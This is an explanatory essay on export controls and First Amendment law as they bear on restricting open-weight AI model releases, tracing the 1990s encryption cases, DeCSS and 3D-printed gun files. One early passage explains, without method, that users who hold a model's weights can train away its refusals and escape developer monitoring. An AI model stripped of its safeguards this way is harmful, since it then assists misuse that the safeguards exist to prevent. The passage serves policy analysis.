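# Should governments restrict the release of open-weight AI models? Dual-use rules, export controls and free speech

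## Open weights, export rules and the First Amendment: the basic terms

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models this way. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. People who want governments to restrict open releases fear that a capable model, once public, will help criminals break into computers or build biological weapons. Their opponents answer that open models serve research, privacy and competition, and that in the United States a ban on publishing one may violate the First Amendment, which protects speech. The American dispute therefore involves both export control law and First Amendment law, which rarely overlap.

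### What a weights file is

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The architecture fixes the order of the operations. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by, and there are often many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly until the predictions improve. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains in a footnote that the weights and architecture together make up the entire working model. The weights are stored as a large file of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read a text.

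Weights are awkward to classify. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read, and a compiler turns it into object code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the main American export rules, defines object code as the compiled form that equipment can execute. Weights are neither, because nobody wrote them and no compiler produced them from source code. They also differ from a research paper, which describes how its authors built a model but leaves the reader to gather the data and pay for the training. Someone who has the weights can skip both steps. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy of the model.

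Access to a hosted model gives a user much less than access to its weights. The user sends a question over the internet, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and sends back an answer. The weights stay on those computers. The provider can also log the exchange, filter it, or close the account.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though they are often used as synonyms. Open-source software comes with the source code from which others can rebuild the program. The nearest equivalent for a model would include the training data and training code, which many open-weight developers don't release. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, described a spectrum of openness in which a developer can release or withhold the weights, code, data and documentation separately. A person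 with only the weights can't reconstruct how the model was made but can run it and train it further, which is why the export question is mostly about the weights.

### Removable safeguards and permanent copies

Two properties of a published weights file drive the dispute.

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse certain requests, filters questions and answers, and can monitor for misuse. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded model doesn't include them. It does include the trained refusals, but a user who can alter the weights can train them away. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users can often do this easily, but he opposes a ban on open models. He hopes for methods that remove dangerous abilities before release, so that removing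 the refusals would uncover little that is dangerous.

The other property is that nobody can recall published weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein reports that the company withdrew both models from all users within hours. A developer that has published its weights cannot withdraw them this way. It can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but the copies on other people's machines keep working.

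Depending partly on their size, some open models run on a personal device and others need specialised hardware. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Takedown requests are easier to direct at a data centre, whose owner officials can contact, than at someone running a model on a laptop at home, who is harder to find. Many users want to run models independently of the developer. A hospital or bank, for example, can use its own machines and send the developer no confidential data, but this also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

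### How the export rules work

Export lawyers call an item dual-use if it has both civilian and military (or otherwise seriously harmful) uses. In the United States, such items fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The legal authority for the EAR comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and may require a licence to export them, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

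BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* says that an exporter's duties depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will use it for, and what else the recipient does. The exporter first checks whether the EAR apply. They don't apply to items that another agency controls exclusively or, with a few exceptions, to software and technology already available to the public. Nearly everything else in the United States is "subject to the EAR", which means that BIS has jurisdiction over it, but many such items need no licence for most destinations.

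The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's rules for military items, covering the defence articles and services on the US Munitions List. An item that falls only under ITAR is ruled out of the EAR at the first check, so the EAR's exclusion for published material doesn't apply to it.

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an "export" includes any transmission out of the United States, such as an email. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Object code is exempt from the deemed-export rule. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and AI laboratories employ many such people.

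It is much less clear whether answering a foreigner's question on a hosted model counts as an export. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, but the June order put that tradition in doubt.

Each entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN, such as 4E091. The first digit gives one of ten categories, the letter gives one of five groups, and the last three digits indicate the type of control and tell entries apart, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. BIS created that entry in January 2025 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It never enforced the rule that contained the entry, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS removed the entry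 in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a catch-all category called EAR99. Model weights are now in that category, unless an entry written for another purpose happens to cover a particular model. BIS can also give an unlisted item a temporary classification number while it decides what to do.

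For a listed item, the exporter then checks the destination. Each ECCN lists one or more reasons for control, and a chart marks with an X which of those reasons require a licence for each country. In a hypothetical example from BIS, an exporter is shipping a $10,000 item to Chad, and the item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism. One X is enough to require a licence, unless the exporter can use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export on stated conditions. One exception in the example doesn't apply because it is limited to $5,000. Another might apply, so the exporter has to check its conditions.

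The last checks apply whether or not an item is listed. An exporter may not deal with people whom BIS has barred from exports, supply items for certain uses, or break the embargo rules for countries such as Iran and North Korea.

BIS can also send a company a confidential "is-informed" letter telling it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. Rozenshtein writes that BIS used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic.

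### The exclusion for published material

Most of these export rules may never apply to open weights. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include release through subscriptions, libraries, open conferences and public internet sites. Because the exclusion covers both technology and software, applying it doesn't require deciding which of the two a weights file is.

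Under the condition about further dissemination, a developer that gives its weights only to approved applicants and forbids them to share the file has not published it. But the exclusion does cover a manuscript, a dataset, algorithms or "some other representation of knowledge" that a researcher sends privately to foreign co-authors, or to people doing fundamental research, intending it to become public if accepted for publication.

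BIS has also made two exceptions to the exclusion. The EAR still covers published encryption software that doesn't meet extra conditions, and files on the internet that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Both exceptions have a long history of litigation. They are precedents for controlling published weights, because the exclusion is a regulation and BIS has twice amended it when it thought a kind of published file was too dangerous to leave uncontrolled.

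### One file, sent two ways

Suppose a laboratory in California has trained a model and kept the weights private. An engineer there emails them to a colleague in Berlin. The email is an export because it sends the weights out of the country. The weights are unpublished, so they are subject to the EAR. The control list no longer names weights, so the engineer classifies them as EAR99 and can ignore the country chart. The engineer still has to check that the colleague is not on a list of barred recipients and has no forbidden use in mind. If both conditions are met, the email needs no licence.

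Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the colleague is in Tehran, the embargo rules apply. If BIS has sent the laboratory an is-informed letter about this model and this kind of transfer, even the email to Berlin needs a licence. If the colleague is a German citizen working in California on a visa, giving her the file is probably a deemed export to Germany. This is not certain, because a developer could argue that weights resemble object code, since machines run them and people can't read them. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay treat weights as technology, which would bring them under the deemed-export rule.

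Now the laboratory posts the same file on a public website, with no limit on who may download it or pass it on. The file drops out of the EAR at the second check, before anyone asks about classification or destination. The colleague in Berlin, the colleague in California and a stranger in Tehran can all download it without a licence under these rules. (Treasury's sanctions are a separate matter, and the EAR's ban on Americans supporting weapons proliferation still applies to published material.)

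So the rules can restrict one private email more than a release to the whole world. One reason is that licensing individual copies achieves little once a rival can download the original. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the exclusion also expresses First Amendment values of free access to information. But the exclusion is awkward to apply to the first upload, because it protects a file that "has been made available". A laboratory that uploaded its weights in defiance of an is-informed letter would be relying on the upload itself to take the file outside the rules.

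### The First Amendment tests

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts still allow some restrictions, and how strictly they review one depends on what kind it is.

A content-based rule, such as a ban on publishing instructions for making explosives, restricts speech because of its subject or message. A content-neutral rule applies regardless of what the speaker says, like a limit on loudspeakers at night.

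Content-based rules usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few rules survive this test. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the rule serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. The classic example is a requirement to get an official's permission before publishing. Courts apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints.

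An export licence for publication would look a lot like that classic case. The choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny is harder to predict, because lawmakers can cover the same models with differently worded rules. They could restrict models that can explain how to grow a pathogen, which is a rule based on what a model would tell its user, or they could set a compute threshold and restrict models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is a rule based on an amount of arithmetic. All of this assumes that publishing weights is speech, which is disputed.

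### The choices on the table

In 2024 NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered three options: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It advised against restriction at that time. Models have become far more capable since then, and there are now five main proposals, which are more specific than the 2024 options.

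- The government could leave publication unrestricted, which is roughly where the EAR stand today. Some supporters would go further and pay for open models. Hedlin wants Washington to commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe American ones, because he expects a ban to hand the field to China.
- It could require testing before release. In the mild version a developer tests for dangerous abilities, reports the results and then publishes as it likes. If the developer must pass the test first, the requirement is a licence in all but name.
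- It could require a licence for each release above some threshold. The EAR already have the forms and the officials for this, but BIS would have to control weights again and cut a third hole in the published exclusion. Prior restraint is the obvious objection.
- It could ban publication outright for models above a certain capability or compute threshold. That spares officials the case-by-case judgement, at the price of the heaviest burden on whatever speech is involved.
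- It could ban the use of foreign open models, which would fall on the people who download a model and leave American publishers alone. Export rules are the wrong tool for that, since the file is coming in. Hedlin counts most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, so a ban on American publication would leave those untouched, while a ban on use would bind Americans and nobody else.

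## Encryption source code: Karn, Bernstein and Junger

For much of the 1990s, an American needed a government licence to post strong encryption code on a public website, because foreigners could download it. An engineer, a mathematician and a law professor each sued. People who oppose restricting open weights often cite their cases to argue that "code is speech". The courts' rulings were narrower than that, and the government relaxed its rules before any of the three cases ended.

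### Munitions on a floppy disk

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies intercept foreign communications, and good encryption makes that harder. The State Department therefore put encryption software on the US Munitions List, which also covers tanks, military body armour and radar, and required a licence to export it.

In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law. Meanwhile, in 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. A reader abroad could scan the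 pages, correct the errors and compile the program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version in 1997.

MIT Press had some reason to think a book was safe to export, because the State Department had already let one book of encryption code leave the country. Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked the department in February 1994 about Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which prints source code for several strong ciphers. Within three weeks the department told him that its rules did not cover the book. He then asked about a floppy disk holding the same source code, and the department classified it as a "defense article", which needed a licence. Karn mocked the distinction on his web page, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, since foreigners could type in the code from the book.

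Karn lost two appeals inside the department and sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. Karn had argued that the code was already in the public domain, which ITAR exempted. The government answered that the exemption covered only "technical data", which did not include encryption software. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such classifications. The bar didn't extend to constitutional claims, so he still had to consider the First Amendment.

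Karn argued that the disk was pure speech because programmers could read the source code, including comments that a computer ignores. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected both the code and the comments. He treated the export rule as content-neutral because the government wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications, which had nothing to do with any idea the code expressed. He therefore applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, and Richey held that the export rule passed.

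Karn also argued that the control achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to examine this claim because he saw it as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy judgement, which he thought courts should not second-guess. He added that without the rule, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products.

He also found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, since Karn conceded that typing or scanning the printed code took more time and effort. This does take more work, but the PGP volunteers later had to scan their books only once, and then anyone could download the result.

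### From weapon to dual-use item

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. This made encryption software a dual-use item but changed little for publishers. Under *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (the predecessor of BIS), exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The EAR's exclusion for published software would have exempted any code that someone posted publicly, so the bureau made encryption software ineligible for it. The bureau did not control printed books but reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could scan, which would have closed the route PGP had taken.

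The bureau explained that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" to encrypt, not for any information the software might convey. The government had won *Karn* with much the same reasoning. The President also declared that exports could do harm even where foreigners could get comparable products elsewhere, and that courts could not review this without exposing classified information. So the licensing process now also excluded the objection about foreign availability, which Richey had declined to hear.

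The licence also gave the government leverage over product design. For two years, companies could export moderately strong (56-bit) encryption if they promised to work on products that let officials with legal authority recover the original text.

### Bernstein and the licence to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a paper full of equations and in two programs written in C, and later wrote instructions in English for programming a computer to run it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. He sued in February 1995.

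Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, repeatedly ruled for Bernstein. In April 1996, a few weeks after Richey's decision, she ruled that source code was speech. No court had done so before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She struck down the State Department's rules that December and the Commerce Department's in August 1997. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

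Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) agreed with Patel. Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the rules as a whole and not just their application to the challenger. Courts allow this against a licensing scheme if officials have wide discretion over who may speak and the scheme is closely enough connected to expression.

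Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that officials clearly had this discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave them no more specific guidance. The government promised that officials would not discriminate by content. Fletcher replied that the doctrine exists so that speakers don't have to depend on officials' good faith.

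It was harder to decide whether the scheme was connected to expression. Fletcher based her answer on the fact that cryptographers write source code partly for each other to read. Bernstein had submitted statements from cryptographers who used source code to set out a method exactly, so that colleagues could compile it and look for weaknesses. Fletcher compared this to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. She reasoned that a law requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would plainly be a prior restraint, even if they could have used words instead.

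The government conceded that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, but argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something without the user learning anything from it. The weaker of Fletcher's two answers was that source code can't directly control a computer, since someone has to compile it first. In Karn's case, the government's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* pointed out that compiling takes seconds, and that programs in some languages, such as BASIC and Perl, run straight from the source code.

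Her other answer, which doesn't depend on the compiler, was that if even "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removed constitutional protection, the government would gain power over more and more speech as computers improved. She gave the example of a computer that obeys spoken commands. People would keep their rights in what they say aloud even though a machine could act on it.

The government also argued that the export rules were a general law that happened to affect some speech, like a building code that a newspaper must follow when it builds a printing plant. Fletcher disagreed, because the rules named source code and regularly subjected cryptographers' work to official review. She held that Bernstein could challenge the rules and struck them down as a prior restraint, citing the officials' discretion and the lack of safeguards, including a firm deadline and review by a court.

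Fletcher stressed that the majority's holding was narrow. It applied to source code, as cryptographers used it, under this particular licensing scheme. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and Fletcher wrote that "much of it surely is not". It also did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, so it did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

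### The dissent on function

Judge Thomas Nelson would have rejected the facial challenge. He considered source code mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and exporting it more like conduct than speech. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use it to discuss ideas, but he thought most people who obtain encryption code can't read it and don't want to, because their aim is to keep their messages secret.

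The Ninth Circuit judges on both sides were describing real users: Fletcher looked at the people who write and study cryptographic code, while Nelson looked at everyone who might receive it. Which group matters depends partly on the kind of lawsuit. A successful facial challenge strikes down the rules for everyone, including a company that ships code only for its function, so Nelson thought the typical export should decide that kind of challenge. He would have let Bernstein argue separately that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own research. Under Nelson's reasoning, a researcher could therefore lose a challenge to the whole scheme and still win the right to publish a particular piece of code.

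The exemption for printed books helped both sides. Nelson took it as evidence that the government was targeting what the code does, because scholars could still print the same code in articles and books. Fletcher thought it didn't matter that cryptographers had another way to publish. But the exemption weakened the government's practical case, since a foreign intelligence service could easily scan the printed code.

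The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but wrote separately that Nelson had a valid point about function. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case, but it never did.

### Junger and intermediate scrutiny

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. Under the Commerce rules, posting them was an export unless he took steps to keep foreigners out. In 1997 he asked the department to classify his material. It decided that four of his five programs were controlled encryption software. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

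A federal trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against Junger in 1998. Gwin thought people overwhelmingly export encryption code to transfer a function, and Nelson quoted him at length in *Bernstein*. Junger appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a three-judge Sixth Circuit panel unanimously reversed Gwin. The judges held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. They compared code to musical scores, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate, and noted that the First Amendment covers music. They agreed with Gwin that code also has a function, but said this doesn't remove its protection. Instead, judges should consider that function when deciding how far the government may regulate code.

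The court chose intermediate scrutiny as the test, citing *O'Brien*, the draft-card case that Richey had used. It accepted that national security can outweigh an interest in protected speech. But it quoted a later Supreme Court decision, *Turner Broadcasting*, under which the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will relieve them "in a direct and material way". The court found that the record did not settle whether the export rules met this standard.

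This differs from *Karn*, even though both courts drew on *O'Brien*. Richey would not ask whether foreigners already had the code. *Turner* requires a court to ask a similar question, because a rule that withholds a program from people who can easily get it elsewhere may do little to reduce harm. The Sixth Circuit did not apply the test. The government had rewritten the rules while the appeal was pending, so the judges sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge.

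### The government changes the rules

By then the *Bernstein* opinion no longer had legal force. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in an order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the appeal. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced a new encryption policy, which the Commerce Department put into effect in January 2000.

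The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad, often after a one-time technical review. The rule also let people publish open-source encryption code without review if they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. The bureau said that posting code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country.

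Each lawsuit then faded out:

- Karn's case was already back in the trial court. In January 1997 the appeals court in Washington had returned it without reaching the First Amendment, because the move to Commerce had changed which statute applied. A new judge had granted an evidentiary hearing in February 1999, according to Karn. After the 2000 rule Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot, and wrote that he had got everything he wanted in practice.
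- Bernstein's lawyers asked for their case to go back to the trial court so that it could consider the new rules, as the case files of EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group) record. The larger panel never reheard the appeal. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the rules against researchers. Patel relied on those promises and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. She added that Bernstein could return if the government made a concrete threat against him.
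- Junger settled. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he explained that he had not wanted to risk his victory in the Sixth Circuit.

A law blog post, also titled *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accused the government of easing its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. The timing fits this account, since the 1996 transfer came weeks before Patel ruled against the State Department, and the 2000 rule came before the Ninth Circuit could rehear the appeal. But litigation probably doesn't fully explain the changes. The new policy gave commercial exporters far more than Bernstein had asked for, and the bureau's stated aims included simpler rules and new foreign sales for American companies. Whatever its motives, the government avoided a final judgment on whether it could require a licence to publish source code.

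### The rule for published encryption code today

BIS has loosened the rule further since 2000. In January 2011 it extended the relief to software built from public source code, including exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Sudan. The Register's *Feds relax export curbs on open-source crypto* (2011) quotes a lawyer for software companies as saying the change had "a very modest impact".

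Under BIS's *Encryption items* (section 742.15 of the EAR), encryption source code that anyone can obtain is no longer subject to the regulations. In 2000 the regulations still covered it but gave standing permission to export it. Publishers now have to notify the government only if they use "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means methods that no standards body has adopted and nobody has published. They must email BIS and a second government address with the location of the code or a copy of it. A student in Bernstein's position, with a new cipher of his own, might still have to send that email, but he would not have to wait for a reply.

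According to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, public object code (compiled programs) is also outside the rules when the matching source code is public and the publisher has sent any required notice. A company can't exempt its own product from the rules just by including open-source encryption in it, because BIS treats the combination as a new item.

This system is much less restrictive than the one Bernstein challenged. The government learns about some code when it is published, but this provision gives it no power to stop publication. Compared with the proposals for open weights, it is closer to a reporting duty than to a licence.

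### Is code speech?

The slogan started as one side's argument. In Bernstein's case, Epps's *Brief of Amicus Curiae* (1997) argued on behalf of outside parties that "computer code is speech" for First Amendment purposes. Dixon's *When Efforts To Conceal May Actually Reveal* (2000) described the claim as the position of privacy advocates and cryptographers, and noted that courts disagreed about how strictly to review the export rules. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* presented *Junger* as the first federal appeals ruling to protect programming languages. The Ninth Circuit had issued such a ruling eleven months earlier, but had since withdrawn its opinion.

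The slogan describes the law too broadly in one respect. Both appeals courts were considering source code and relied on the fact that programmers use it to communicate with each other. Neither held that object code is speech. Patel's order in *Bernstein* covered object code, but the Ninth Circuit left that part in place only because the rules treated all encryption items together and the judges were unwilling to rewrite them line by line. The courts' reasoning about source code depends on human readers, so it is hard to apply to model weights.

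The government can still win when code counts as speech, although the slogan suggests otherwise. Karn lost even though the judge assumed that the First Amendment protected his disk. In Junger's case, the judges ruled that it protected his programs but said that national security might still justify the restriction. Bernstein won because the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards, and better-drafted rules could fix both problems. None of the three courts held that the government may never require a licence to publish source code.

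Of the three cases, only *Junger* set a binding precedent, and only for the federal courts in four states. *Karn* is a trial court's decision, which other judges may follow or ignore. Lawyers can still quote the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

People who publish encryption code today are therefore relying mainly on a regulation that BIS could amend. BIS has never conceded the constitutional point, and section 742.15 still includes a 1996 statement that the government controls encryption software for its functional capacity, not its informational value. If BIS brought back the licence requirement, a cryptographer in Ohio could rely on *Junger* to show that the First Amendment protects source code. The government would then have to prove that the requirement prevented real harm, which it never had to do in the 1990s.

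## DVD decryption code and printable gun files

Cryptographers and students learned from the source code in the encryption cases, but most people who want a program that unlocks DVDs or a file for printing a gun just want to use it. A federal appeals court has upheld an order against posting the DVD program. Courts have heard cases about gun files for more than a decade, but no appeals court has decided whether the files are speech.

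### The order against posting DeCSS

When film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, they encrypted the discs with a system called CSS so that only licensed players could show the films. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. He then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypts a disc and saves the film as an ordinary file. He was apparently trying to make a player for Linux, an operating system that no licensed player supported. Two months later Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted an article about DeCSS on his website, with the source code and object code at the end. He said leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

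Eight studios sued Eric Corley over the DVD decryption program DeCSS under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act bans offering the public a tool for getting around access controls on copyrighted work if the tool is designed mainly for that purpose, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. After a trial in New York, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that carried it. Corley appealed, and the Second Circuit upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001).

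The appeals judges agreed with Corley that code, including object code, can be speech. They reasoned that a novel written in 1s and 0s would still be a novel, and the trial evidence showed that experienced programmers can read object code. A programmer learns something from reading a program, even if the program also runs on a computer. But the judges did not count a command to the computer as speech, so DeCSS had both speech and non-speech parts.

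Corley compared code to a blueprint or a recipe. The judges answered that a recipe does nothing until someone understands it and cooks, while a program may need only one click. They quoted Kaplan's view that once such a program is released, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. Every recipient can also pass on perfect copies of the program and the films.

The judges then compared DeCSS to a skeleton key. A ban on keys that open jail cells would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had a slogan on them. Similarly, the act applied to DeCSS because the program unlocked discs, whatever a programmer might learn from reading its code. The judges therefore used intermediate scrutiny, and the order passed that test. The test doesn't require the least restrictive method, so it didn't matter that Congress could have relied on punishing the people who copied films. Corley also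 hadn't suggested a way to share the code with readers without giving everyone the tool.

There was little evidence that the order would reduce piracy. Hundreds of websites had begun posting DeCSS by the end of 1999, and it was still widely available when Kaplan ruled. He had only indirect evidence that it had led to piracy, though he hoped his decision would deter others. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit wrote that the order "plainly serves" the government's interest and did not ask how much piracy it would prevent. A year earlier, in *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit had wanted proof that a restriction would materially reduce the harm. The *Corley* test is easier to meet for a government trying to restrict a file that is already widely copied.

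In *Corley*, however, Congress had defined the forbidden tools, and a judge applied the definition after a trial. There was no licence requirement like the one in *Bernstein*, where officials decided who could publish, with almost no limits on their discretion.

### The Liberator and the State Department

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, publishes files for making guns at home. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department wrote that the files might be technical data under ITAR, its rules for military items, and that posting them might be an unlicensed export. It told the company to take them down until the department had classified them. The company complied, but other websites already had copies. The classification took about two years.

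In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let the company publish its gun files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his decision by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State*.

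The majority compared the harm that a mistake in either direction would do, without deciding whether the files were speech or whether the company would probably win. The company would lose time if the court wrongly kept the files offline, but it could still publish after winning. If the court wrongly allowed publication, foreign websites would keep the files more or less forever, even if the government later won.

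Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the majority should have considered the constitutional claim, because the company was losing its right to speak in the meantime. She thought the files were speech and the government was restricting them because of their subject, which called for strict scrutiny. She also considered it a prior restraint to require approval before posting. Finally, she doubted that Congress had meant the President's power over arms exports to cover an American posting files on an American website.

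The majority's argument applies to any file that nobody can recall once it is published, including model weights. It favours the government most at the start of a lawsuit, before a court has examined the government's case. But Jones's concern about the delay was reasonable, because the company kept the files offline for five years and no appeals court ever decided whether the government had been entitled to demand that.

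### The settlement and the states' suits

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. In June 2018 the State Department settled, agreeing to let people publish the files, work on taking them off the Munitions List, and pay nearly $40,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs.

A group of states led by Washington then sued the department. On 31 July 2018, the day before the company's planned release, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the change, and in November 2019 he set it aside. He relied on administrative law, finding that the department had argued for years that the files endangered national security and had not properly explained why it had changed its position. Lasnik recognised the company's First Amendment interest but noted that it could still mail or email the files to people within the United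 States.

The government tried again in January 2020 with a formal rule. BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) moved most civilian guns, and the files for making them, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The states sued over the files, and another Seattle judge blocked that part of the transfer three days before it was due to take effect. The Ninth Circuit lifted his injunction in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Karn had faced a similar bar in his encryption case. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), Commerce took over the files on 26 May 2021, and everyone had to treat them as munitions until then.

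### The exception for gun files in section 734.7(c)

Moving the files to Commerce's jurisdiction could have freed them from export controls entirely, because section 734.7 excludes published information. BIS's 2018 proposal would have had this effect, but after many commenters objected, BIS added paragraph (c) to that section to prevent it.

Under the text in eCFR, a posted file stays under control only if it is for producing a complete firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that American law treats as the gun), and the gun falls under one of four entries on the control list. The file must also be "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled machine tool or similar equipment. A company needs BIS's permission to post such a file for the whole world.

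BIS gives G-code and AMF as examples of formats. G-code lists the machine's movements. AMF describes the object's shape, which other software has to slice into layers before a printer can make it. So a file can apparently count as ready even if it needs more software to work.

The rule still exempts a printed book or an article about how the gun works. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that "communication of ideas regarding such software or technology is freely permitted". The rule also does not cover transfers between Americans inside the country, so a publisher can still distribute files domestically if it screens out foreigners.

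The gun exception is one sentence in the regulations. BIS could write a similar exception for model weights, but it would probably have to put some weights back on the control list first, because paragraph (c) applies only to guns on that list.

This is a precedent for drafting such a rule, but it doesn't establish that the rule is constitutional. The states objected that the transfer to Commerce controlled the files too loosely, and the Ninth Circuit decided only that courts could not review the transfer. Neither had reason to consider whether paragraph (c) violates the First Amendment.

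### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit's test

New Jersey also acted on its own. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for the state's residents. The company took its downloads offline and mailed customers USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the state made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. This law is broader than the federal exception because it applies to a drive mailed from one American to another and covers magazines and other components.

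The company and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law. Courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years about which of them should hear the case. The case ended up in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. A unanimous panel ruled for the state in February 2026.

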